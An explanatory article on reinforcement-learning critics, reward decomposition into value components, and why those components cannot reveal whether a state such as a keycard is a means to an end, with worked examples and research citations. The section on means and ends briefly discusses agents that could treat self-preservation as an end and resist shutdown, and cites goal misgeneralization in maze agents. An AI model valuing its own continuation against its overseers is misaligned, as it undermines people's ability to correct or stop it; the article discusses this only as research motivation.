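# Why splitting a critic's value by reward source does not label instrumental subgoals

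## What is a critic, and what makes something a means rather than an end?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent might steer a robot, play a board game or control a refinery. At each step, it receives some information about its surroundings and selects an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring in the most total reward.

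Many of these agents also learn to predict their future reward, and the part that makes the predictions is called the critic. Its predictions can be read before the agent acts, so the critic is an obvious place to look for what the agent is working towards. Some designs keep a separate prediction for each source of reward. How much a reader can learn from these predictions depends on what the critic predicts and how it does so.

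### Reward and value

The standard textbook account is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They use "state" informally to mean whatever information the agent has about its environment. For a robot, that might include its position, its battery charge and what it is holding. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The reward is a single number that arrives after each step. Designers often build it as a sum of several terms, such as a positive term for delivering parcels and a penalty for crashing, but the agent normally receives only the total.

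The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, and the usual way to make "long run" precise is to count later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step counts as 10, the same reward one step later counts as 9, and one step after that as 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as the next one.

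The value of a state is the discounted return that the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Reward that the agent has already collected does not count towards it. Value also depends on the policy, so a room next to a gold mine has little value for an agent whose policy is to turn round and leave.

Sutton and Barto point out that a state may always yield a low reward and still have a high value, because states with high rewards regularly follow it. They call rewards primary and values secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict. But the agent should use value to make decisions, because choosing the highest immediate reward at every step would often mean missing larger rewards later.

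A critic is the part of a learning agent that estimates value. The name comes from actor–critic methods, in which the actor holds the policy and selects actions, while the critic evaluates how well the agent is doing. The actor's learning rule uses these evaluations to determine which actions to make more likely. Sutton and Barto use the word more narrowly, only for value estimates that the agent also uses to update other value estimates. This section uses the broader sense. In both senses, a critic predicts reward but does not provide it.

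### A robot that needs a keycard

A small invented example illustrates the definitions. A delivery robot starts in a corridor and moves to a cell, where it picks up a keycard on arrival. It then goes through a locked door, which opens only if the robot has the card, into a storeroom, and from there into a lab. Entering the storeroom gives a reward of +10 for collecting a parcel. Entering the lab gives +5 for collecting a sample and ends the episode (one complete run). No other step gives a reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot's policy is to take this route every time.

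Locked doors and keys are common in this research. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a test environment called KeyDoorEnv, in which the agent picks up a key by reaching its cell, and the door acts as a wall unless the agent has the key.

The easiest way to find the values is to start from the far end of the route. In the lab the episode is over and no more reward can come, so the lab's value is 0. For the other three places, the value is the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the place where that step leads:

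V(storeroom) = 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5

V(card cell) = 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5

V(corridor) = 0 + 0.9 × 14.5 = 13.05

This relation between a state's value and its successor's value is the Bellman equation. It takes its simplest form here because nothing in the building happens by chance. When chance is involved, the equation averages over the possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities.

The storeroom has a value of only 5, even though the robot has just earned 10 there, because value counts only future reward. The robot receives the parcel reward as it steps into the room, so once it is inside, only the sample reward is still ahead. For the same reason, the card cell has the highest value in the building, although the robot earns nothing for arriving there or for picking up the card. Neither reward term includes the card, so a robot that picked it up and then stood still forever would earn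 zero.

### How the value travels backwards

A critic does not usually get a floor plan to calculate from. It starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them while the agent moves about. Sutton set out the theory of one family of methods for doing this, temporal-difference learning, in an article of 1988 that contained the first formal results about them. The simplest member of the family makes one correction after every step:

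V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward that came with the step. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and r + γV(s′), which is slightly better informed because it includes one step of real experience.

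The better-informed estimate still contains a guess, V(s′). Bootstrapping means updating a state's value from the estimated value of the next state. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent actually received. Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a drive home from work. A driver leaves the office at six and expects to need 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees that it is raining, and now expects to need another 35. She can raise her estimate for the office from 30 towards 40 minutes right away, before she gets home.

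In the keycard example, three runs are enough. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the step size is 1, so each update completely replaces the old estimate.

| | Corridor | Card cell | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 9 | 14.5 | 5 |
| After run 3 | 13.05 | 14.5 | 5 |

In the first run, the step from the corridor to the card cell leaves the corridor's estimate at zero, because the step brings no reward and the card cell's estimate is still zero. The next two steps bring reward, and the estimates for the card cell and the storeroom rise to 10 and 5. In the second run, the step from the corridor to the card cell still brings no reward, but the card cell's estimate is now 10, so the update raises the corridor's estimate to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This increase comes entirely from the critic's existing estimate for the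 card cell. Later in the same run, the card cell's own estimate rises to 14.5 because its update now includes the storeroom's estimate of 5. The third run then raises the corridor's estimate again to reflect that increase.

A real critic would use a smaller step size, so that one lucky or unlucky run did not overwrite what it had learned from earlier runs. With α = 0.1, the first run would raise the card cell only to 1. Value would still spread backwards along the route, from places that give reward to places that do not.

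Psychologists knew this pattern in animals long before the temporal-difference update was written down. Sutton and Barto recount an experiment of Ivan Pavlov's in which a dog had already learned that the sound of a metronome meant food. An assistant then repeatedly showed the dog a black square followed by the metronome, without giving it food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Temporal-difference learning produces the same effect because a jump from a low V(s) to a high γV(s′) adds to the error exactly as a reward does.

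Bootstrapping corrects guesses with other guesses, but the estimates provably converge on the true values if the policy is fixed, the critic keeps a separate entry for each state, and the step size shrinks in a suitable way. There is no equally broad guarantee for a critic that has to generalize across millions of states, typically with a neural network. The keycard robot's critic has three entries to learn and its task involves no randomness, so the values 13.05, 14.5 and 5 are exactly right.

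### Means, ends and the link between them

An end here is something that is rewarded directly. The keycard robot has two ends, the parcel and the sample. A means, also called an instrumental subgoal, is a state, object or condition that has value because it makes an end reachable. The card is a means because it opens the storeroom door, and this fact about the building is the means-end link. Sutton and Barto's everyday example of this kind of value is money, which people work for only because of what having it predicts.

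The link between a means and its end lies in the environment and need not appear in the reward function. If a locksmith fitted a new lock, the card would become useless, but both payments would stay the same. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the same arrangement in Keys and Chests, a maze where only chests give reward. The keys have no intrinsic value, but they have instrumental value because the agent needs one for every chest.

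Something can be both an end and a means. The storeroom gives a reward of 10 on arrival, and it is also the way to the lab. The remaining 5 of its value is entirely its value as a means, since it comes from the sample in the lab.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, make the same distinction for human goals. They call ends terminal goals, which they tie to reward, and means instrumental goals, which they tie to value. In their opening example, an AI assistant watches a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case she would much prefer a healthier ice cream. The assistant cannot tell which is true from her choice alone.

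An ordinary means loses its value when its link to the end breaks, at least if the agent keeps learning. Once the metronome in a Pavlovian experiment stops leading to food, the animal's response to it fades, and so does its response to anything that merely predicted the metronome. Sutton and Barto show the same rise and fall in a simulation of temporal-difference learning. A means is terminalized if the agent goes on valuing or pursuing it after the link is gone. A robot that still hunted for keycards in a building without locks would have terminalized the card. Similarly, the agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) went out of their way to collect all the keys in mazes that held twice as many keys as chests. Any learner needs some time to notice that the link has broken, so how long a means can keep its value before it counts as terminalized is a matter of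 judgement.

Safety researchers care which of an agent's values are means because the people in charge can influence a means through the goal it serves. An agent that keeps itself running only to deliver parcels has no reason to stay on once there are no parcels to deliver, whereas an agent that values staying on as an end has that reason whatever its task. In the long-standing argument about shutdown, self-preservation is a means to almost any goal. Marklund and colleagues describe a separate way that an agent could come to treat it as an end.

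The keycard robot is far simpler than any system that raises such worries, so it is a good test of what we can learn from a critic's values. Its critic is fully trained and its estimates are exact. An engineer inspects the critic and finds that it assigns a value of 14.5 to the state in which the robot stands in the card cell, holding the card, with the storeroom door ahead. What can she learn about the card from that number?

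## What does a critic split by reward term record?

The value 14.5 is the critic's estimate of the discounted reward that lies ahead of the card cell. The engineer cannot tell from it whether that reward comes from parcels, samples or both, because the critic learned only from the total. A split critic learns a separate value estimate, called a component, for each term of the reward, and adds the components whenever the agent needs the total.

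### Why the components add up to the total

Suppose the reward at each step is w₁a + w₂b, where a is the payment for parcels and b is the payment for samples. The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed numbers that set how much each payment counts. The discounted return is then

G = (w₁a₁ + w₂b₁) + γ(w₁a₂ + w₂b₂) + γ²(w₁a₃ + w₂b₃) + …

Collecting the parcel payments in one bracket and the sample payments in another gives

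G = w₁(a₁ + γa₂ + γ²a₃ + …) + w₂(b₁ + γb₂ + γ²b₃ + …)

Value is the expected return, and the expectation of a weighted sum equals the same weighted sum of the separate expectations. This rule is known as linearity of expectation, and it means that

V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s)

where V₁ counts only parcel payments and V₂ counts only sample payments. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove the result for any finite number of terms. The terms can depend on one another, as they do when a crash rules out a safe landing. Each term can also be a complicated function of the agent's situation, as long as the designer combines the terms by addition. But every component must use the same discount factor and describe the same policy.

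In the keycard example, both weights are 1. The parcel reward of 10 arrives on the step out of the card cell, so the parcel component is 10 in the card cell and 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the corridor. The sample reward of 5 arrives one step later, so the sample component is 5 in the storeroom, 4.5 in the card cell and 4.05 in the corridor.

| | Corridor | Card cell | Storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel component | 9 | 10 | 0 |
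| Sample component | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Total value | 13.05 | 14.5 | 5 |

The critic can learn these numbers by bootstrapping each component separately. With a step size of 1, the corridor's parcel component reaches 9 in the second run, but its sample component stays at zero until the third run because the sample is one step farther away.

The engineer can now see that about 69 per cent of the card cell's value comes from the parcel. The designer sets those labels by deciding what counts as a term, and a reward can be divided in infinitely many ways. Some divisions serve a purely mathematical purpose. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns separate values for negative and non-negative rewards because it uses logarithms, which negative numbers do not have.

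### Which action comes next?

Most split critics estimate action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. To choose an action, the agent adds up the components for each available action and takes the one with the highest total. After each step, every component i makes its own correction:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

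This is the same temporal-difference update, with rᵢ, the reward from a single term, in place of the total reward. Here a′ is the action that the update assumes the agent will take in the next state. The main methods differ in how they choose a′, and a poor choice violates the condition that all components describe the same policy.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent from subagents that each learn separately from their own reward function. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and selects the action with the highest total. The whole agent reaches a globally optimal policy if the subagents learn with Sarsa, which updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the next action with the highest estimated value. Russell and Zimdars found that the whole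 agent behaves suboptimally if each subagent uses the next action that is best for its own reward.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) used separate Q-learning for each reward term to speed up learning, accepting that the summed values would generally not lead to an optimal policy. Their network has one output, or head, per reward term. A head that predicts reward from one piece of fruit needs only the agent's location and whether the fruit is still there as input, so it has far less to learn than a critic for the whole game.

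Their best-known result came from the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where their agent scored 25,304 points from a fixed start, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. The agent had a lot of built-in knowledge about the game. Each head averaged over all possible next actions, so it estimated what Ms. Pac-Man would collect by moving at random. The heads' values add up correctly because they all describe the same random policy, but the agent doesn't follow that policy. When only a few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the others, and the agent had trouble finishing levels until the researchers rescaled the scores.

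The keycard example does not expose the flaw in separate Q-learning, because the same route is best for parcels and for samples. Suppose instead that the parcel and the sample are behind separate doors off the card cell, and that the card works only once. The robot can now collect the parcel for 10 or the sample for 5, but not both. In the score for waiting one step, the parcel component is 0.9 × 10 = 9, calculated as if the robot will open the parcel door next. The sample component is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, calculated as if the robot will open the sample door next. Waiting therefore scores 13.5, while opening the parcel door scores only 10, so the robot waits. The scores are the same on the next step, so it waits again. If both components were calculated as if the robot would open the parcel door, waiting would score 9 + 0 = 9, and the robot would get the parcel.

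In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues call such a trap an attractor. The sum of the components' highest values is always at least as large as the highest summed value, and it is larger wherever the components disagree about the best action. In the maze game Pac-Boy, an agent trained this way with γ = 0.9 went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Lowering γ to 0.4 got it moving but made it short-sighted, and its performance suffered when the researchers added noise to the rewards. They also proved that the total converges to the optimal values if every component follows the whole agent's choice of action and sees the full state. There is no such guarantee for components that see only part of the state.

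### Gold that the agent never collects

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest example of a misleading component. Its CliffWorld is a small grid with gold bars, which give reward without ending the episode, and treasure, cliffs and a monster, which all end it. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent should move up. An agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture moved right instead, hit the wall, and stayed in that cell until the episode ran out.

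The components showed the cause. For every action except moving up, the gold component predicted a reward that the agent never went on to collect. Its update was computed as if the agent, after bumping into the wall, would go for the gold among the cliffs, while the treasure component's update was computed as if the agent would go up and take the treasure. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step of delay reduced the treasure component's value by only 1 per cent, and the predicted gold more than offset that loss.

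Juozapaitis and colleagues used a different rule, called decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ. It finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, then uses that action as a′ in every component. The rule came from earlier work on teams of agents, but they gave the first proof that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. Convergence is easier to prove for the total, because the component updates add up to ordinary Q-learning. The components need a separate argument because their targets shift whenever the action with the highest total value changes. Like proofs for ordinary temporal-difference learning, this one requires separate entries and a shrinking step size. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. In CliffWorld, where the researchers could calculate the exact values, the components of a neural-network version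 of drQ ended up with almost no error, while the errors of the Hybrid Reward Architecture remained large.

Sarsa's components were also accurate in CliffWorld, but they include the consequences of the random actions the agent takes to explore during training. The agent usually stops exploring after training, so the components describe a more error-prone policy than the one it now follows.

MacGlashan and colleagues extended the shared-action approach to actor–critic agents, whose actions can be continuous quantities such as engine thrust. Their method gives the critic one output per reward term and trains each output on its own term. The actor then learns from the sum of the outputs. Their main example, SAC-D, adapts soft actor-critic (SAC) and samples a′ from the current policy. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied, which SAC-D treats as one more reward term.

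A naive version of SAC-D performed much worse than SAC. To avoid overestimates, SAC keeps two critic networks and uses the lower of their predictions. Taking the lower prediction separately for each component made the total too low, so SAC-D picks the network with the lower total and uses all of that network's components. A second change, to the training method, stops large errors in one component from dominating the shared network. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC across eight simulated control tasks, but the second made training much slower. On one task, SAC-D ran 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC.

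| Method | Next action assumed in the update | What each component estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | Reward from one term under the exploring policy |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture, basic version | The action that is best for that component alone | Reward from one term if the agent pursued nothing else |
| drQ | The action with the highest total value | Reward from one term under the agent's best policy |
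| SAC-D | An action drawn from the current policy | Reward from one term under the current policy |

### Using components to explain a choice

An engineer can explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's value components from the first's. Erwig, Fern and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). In the original keycard building, going through the door from the card cell has components (10, 4.5), and waiting for one step first has components (9, 4.05). The difference is (1, 0.45), so going through the door has the higher value for both reward terms.

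With many reward terms, a full list of differences becomes hard to read. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Erwig and colleagues tested the idea on an agent that collected fruit from fixed locations while avoiding lightning, with a separate reward term for each location and one for lightning. In one position, four terms counted against moving right rather than up, by 0.20 in total. The three largest advantages of moving right totaled 0.22, so those three were enough to explain the choice. Across all pairs of actions, a single term was enough in the vast majority of cases.

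Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second list, which shows why each of the chosen advantages is necessary. Suppose an action has advantages of 6, 3 and 1, and disadvantages of 7 and 1. The disadvantages total 8, so the explanation needs the advantages of 6 and 3. Without the 3, the disadvantage of 7 alone would outweigh the remaining 6, so the second list contains only the 7.

These methods compare two distinct actions, which is awkward when an action is a setting on a continuous scale. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure how much each component affects the direction in which the actor adjusts its action. They define the influence of component i as

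Iᵢ = λ ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

where Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the size of the adjustment. The two totals differ only by the weighted component, so its influence depends on how steeply it changes from one action to another. A component can be the largest in the critic and still have no influence, if the agent can expect the same reward from that term whatever it does. To compare components, the researchers usually divide each influence by the sum of them all.

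### What engineers found with them

Most of the practical examples came from two simulated control tasks. In one, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. The reward includes a bonus for landing and penalties for crashing and using fuel. It also includes shaping terms, which guide learning by rewarding things that help with a landing, such as staying upright and approaching the pad slowly.

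Juozapaitis and colleagues expected an agent close to the pad to act mainly to avoid a crash. They found that the shaping terms determined almost all of its choices and the crash penalty hardly mattered. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their influence metric. The shaping terms for position, angle and velocity kept a large share of the influence throughout training, while the crash penalty's influence started high and then declined. They took this as a sign that the agent might rely too heavily on shaping.

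The components also exposed errors in the critics. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive predictions for penalties, which can never be positive. They traced the error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and bootstrapping then amplified them. The error would not have stood out in a critic that predicts only the total, because a total can be positive.

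MacGlashan and colleagues noticed a different error near the end of successful landings, where the prediction for the landing bonus stayed flat although the bonus was getting closer. The simulator waits for many steps after touchdown before giving the bonus. The agent's observations did not change during that time, so the critic could not tell how much longer the wait would be. The researchers added a signal for how long the craft had been still, and the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

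In the second task, Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. It gets a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the falling penalty had far more influence than the reward for progress, and in many episodes the robot stood still. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the weight on the penalty to 0.01 and raised it gradually towards 1 during training, and the robot made faster progress.

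The paper presents these cases as demonstrations of a way to diagnose problems. Both tasks are well-tested benchmarks, and SAC-D eventually learned good policies for them without any of the repairs.

### What non-experts can read from the components

The engineers in these examples already knew how the agents worked. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether other people could use the same information. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each decision. Its critic had six components, one for damage and one for destruction in each of three categories, which were enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

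The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One saw bars showing the components for each possible action, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions. A third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, the participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw it and any explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

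The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the reward bars also did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The prediction results were less favourable. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, all groups did worse than random guessing. At three other decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the control group did best, apparently because some participants struggled with the amount of information. The bars seem to have helped people describe the agent's motives more than predict its next move.

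Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed a mismatch between the components and the trained agent's behavior without knowing anything about the learning algorithm. The components for damage to friendly forts were often strongly negative even for attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend when it had another option. The researchers had trained it with Sarsa, so the components still counted friendly forts that it might hit at random while exploring.

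*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further studies, one with a driving simulation and one with Pacman. The researchers trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked people to identify those priorities. Reward bars helped in both studies. But the critics used the separate updates of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so their components may not have matched the reward the agents would actually collect. For the Pacman agents, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly by inspecting the agents' action values. The studies are therefore good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence of the bars' accuracy.

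All these experiments used small games or simulations. According to the strategy-game study, its results might not hold for more complex games, and more time or more decisions might have changed what people learned. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that explanations based on reward may help laypeople understand an agent, but need further steps before anyone can act on them.

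### Current use and known limits

Split critics remain in use, mainly in research on control and explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) uses reward decomposition as the baseline for a new explanation method. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives each reward term its own branch of the value network and uses a language model to help schedule the terms during training. But some methods for training language models have no learned critic to split. Group relative policy optimization, for example, scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

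MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a critic's components are less informative about an agent's decisions if the agent learns mainly from the rewards it actually received. Their method also requires a reward with several terms, and they studied only terms that add together. They warn that the components are the agent's estimates, which can be wrong.

Even when every estimate is exact, the components describe only the current policy. An engineer can change the weights and immediately recalculate that policy's value, but the components don't show what the agent would do, or how much reward it would get, after retraining with the new weights. Suppose the keycard building had a back door from the corridor straight to the lab. The robot would ignore it, since entering the lab ends the episode and the robot would lose the parcel. The corridor's sample component would still be 4.05, the value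 of a sample three steps away. A robot retrained to collect only samples would use the back door, and the component would rise to 5.

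## Why do the components not name the means?

The split critic gives the engineer two components for the card cell, 10 for the parcel and 4.5 for the sample. She also has the components for the corridor and the storeroom. She wants to know whether the robot needs the card to earn those rewards, but she can't tell from the components, even if they are all exactly right, because they could be the same in a building where the card does nothing.

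### Two buildings, one set of numbers

Imagine two buildings with the same floor plan. In both, the only way to the storeroom runs through a cell that holds a card, and the robot picks up the card whenever it enters that cell. In the locked building, the storeroom door opens only for a robot that has the card, so the card is a means of getting in. In the open building, the door has no lock and the card is useless.

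The robot follows its usual route in both buildings and collects the same rewards, so the components are the same in both. With the parcel component first, they are (9, 4.05) in the corridor, (10, 4.5) in the card cell and (0, 5) in the storeroom.

The component values cannot determine whether the card was a means. From each place on the route, the same rewards follow after the same number of steps in both buildings, so every component has the same value at every visited state. Any rule that uses only these values, however complicated, would therefore give the same answer for both buildings and be wrong about one of them.

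Watching the critic learn doesn't help either, because if it starts from the same estimates in both buildings and the robot drives the same route on every run, each update uses the same reward and next state.

"The card opens the door" is a claim about what would happen if the robot arrived without the card, which it never does. Researchers on causation call a deliberate change to one part of a system, such as taking the card away, an intervention. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine what would happen under an intervention. The two buildings are a small example, because their histories match and they behave differently only when somebody takes the card away.

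*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) makes the nearest published argument about critics. In its example, an agent first chooses between an upper and a lower position. From either one, the better of two final actions earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both first choices therefore have a value of 2, so nobody can tell from the starting state's value which position the agent will pass through. Yau and colleagues conclude that we cannot, in general, recover an agent's expected future states from its action values after training. The engineer's problem is different, because she may know every place the robot will visit and still not know whether one of the things it picks up there makes any difference.

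### Why more reward terms do not help

A designer might split the reward further to narrow down the means. Suppose the parcel reward consists of 6 for a box and 4 for a letter. The card cell then has components of 6, 4 and 4.5 in both buildings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) goes further and splits each component by when the reward arrives. For the card cell, this would show a parcel on the next step and a sample on the step after that. The engineer would learn when to expect each reward, but the timing is also the same in both buildings.

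The same holds for any reward term that depends only on where the robot is, what it is holding, what it does and where it ends up. All of these match at every step of the route, so the term gives the same rewards in both buildings, and its component has the same values. The argument works for any number of such terms.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases. It defines two models of an environment as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both produce the same Bellman updates. On the states along the route, the two buildings meet this definition for the robot's policy and any value function. They don't meet it over all states, because they differ at the door when the robot has no card.

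Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly the ambiguity shrinks as policies and value functions are added to the set. If the rewards are known, the number of free dimensions left in the model of the environment is at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, m is the number of independent policies and k is the number of independent value functions. Extra reward terms can raise k, but k can never exceed |S|. With a single policy and at least two actions, the bound therefore stays above zero. An upper bound above zero doesn't by itself prove that any ambiguity remains, but Grimm and colleagues explain why it does. With fewer policies than actions, no number of value functions can reveal what every action would do.

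Components also merge different routes to the same reward. Suppose the locked building gets a second, unlocked door from the card cell to the storeroom, and the robot uses each door half the time. The parcel component in the card cell is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, as before. It would still be 10 if the robot always took the unlocked door and never used the card.

One kind of split does distinguish the two buildings. It has one term for parcels that the robot reaches by unlocking a door with the card, and another for all other parcels. The components in the card cell would then be 10 and 0 in the locked building, and 0 and 10 in the open one. But to write those terms, the designer must already suspect that the card opens the door, and the lock must send a signal when the card opens it, so the means-end link is built into the definition of the first term. A cruder term, for parcels collected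 while holding the card, would be 10 in both buildings, so it would not distinguish them.

### What bootstrapping passes back

The critic's training data do contain the route. Each update uses a transition: a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In SAC-D, the split actor–critic method of MacGlashan and colleagues, the agent stores transitions in a memory called a replay buffer, and the critic trains on samples from it. An engineer with access to the buffer could see that the robot went from the card cell to the storeroom.

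The update turns each transition into one number per reward term. The corridor's parcel component is 0.9 × 10 = 9, where 10 is the card cell's component. That 10 would be the same whether the card opened the door, the door had no lock, or a porter held it open. A lobby before the corridor would have a parcel component of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, calculated from a number that contains no information about the door.

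In neuroscience, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe what an agent loses by learning this way. Model-based methods learn which state follows each action and calculate values from that. Temporal-difference learning directly updates a stored estimate of cumulative reward without using such a model. The difference appears in detour tasks, which go back to Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. After the agent has learned the shortest path to a reward, the experimenter blocks that path. A model-based agent that learns of the barrier can work out a new path immediately. A temporal-difference learner generally has to travel from the starting point to the changed part of the maze before its values at the start reflect the change.

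The keycard robot would have the same difficulty if a locksmith changed the storeroom lock overnight. In the morning the corridor's components would still be (9, 4.05). With a step size of 1, the robot's first failed attempt at the door would lower the card cell's components from (10, 4.5) to (9, 4.05), and the second would lower them to (8.1, 3.645). The corridor's components would not change until the robot drove from the corridor to the card cell again, because the critic has no entry for "the card opens the door" that a single failure could correct.

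For choosing actions, the lost information often doesn't matter. The robot only needs to find that driving on scores higher than waiting. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes action values in general as a measure of statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, limited to the minimum an agent needs for control. Credit, in the survey's sense, should also reflect how necessary an action was. In the survey's example, the first action alone determines the return, so any later action is optimal but none contributes to the result. Picking up the card in the open building is like one of those later actions, because it comes before both rewards on every run and contributes to neither.

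### Missing information and a missing label

The proof applies to values along the route, but a critic usually also estimates values for states off it. Suppose the engineer takes the card away and puts the robot in the card cell, where its policy is to drive at the door whether or not it has the card. In the open building it gets through and collects both rewards, but in the locked building it keeps hitting the door and earns nothing.

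| Correct components (parcel, sample) | Locked building | Open building |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | (9, 4.05) | (9, 4.05) |
| Card cell, holding the card | (10, 4.5) | (10, 4.5) |
| Storeroom | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Card cell, without the card | (0, 0) | (10, 4.5) |

The last row differs between the two buildings. Action values can differ too, even at a place the robot visits on every run. If picking up the card were a separate action, the value of driving on without it would be zero in the locked building and 14.5 in the open one.

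If the engineer has only the values along the route, she lacks the information she needs. Correct values for every state and action may well contain it, but no output of the critic is labeled "card" or "means", so she would have to know where to look.

Two recent papers show how much such a critic can contain. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to find where an action leads. For an environment without randomness, it becomes

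V(s′) = [ Q(s, a) − r ] / γ

In the card cell, driving through the door has an action value of 14.5 and brings a reward of 10, so the next state must have a value of (14.5 − 10) / 0.9 = 5. The storeroom is the only place on the route with that value. This calculation requires knowing the reward and the discount factor, and every state must have a different value. The smallest gap between values on the route is 1.45, so by Adamczyk's bound the method would still find the right next state if every estimate were within about 0.34 of the true value.

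If several states share a value, the calculation gives a list of possible next states. Adamczyk suggests shortening the list with value functions for other rewards, since the true next state must be on every list. A split critic already has several value functions, so splitting the reward can help recover where an action leads. But for the robot's usual step through the door, the calculation gives the storeroom as the next state in both buildings. The engineer learns something about the card only when she repeats the calculation for the robot without it. In the locked building, the same action without the card has a value of 0, which rules out the storeroom, because entering it would have brought at least 10.

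*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a finite environment without randomness, every transition can be recovered from the policy, a single reward function, and that function's exact action values for all states and actions. This holds for almost all reward functions. With randomness, the paper's general guarantee requires at least as many reward functions as states. Extra reward functions help here, despite the limit that Grimm and colleagues found, because action values also cover actions that the policy never takes.

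The result also limits the argument by Yau and colleagues. Their example depends on a tie, since both positions have a value of 2, and such ties disappear for almost all reward functions. But designers often choose reward functions that do produce ties. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze in which only the goal gives reward. The best achievable value of a cell then depends only on its distance from the goal, so two cells at the same distance have the same value. The argument from the two buildings doesn't need a tie between different places, because it compares the same places in different environments.

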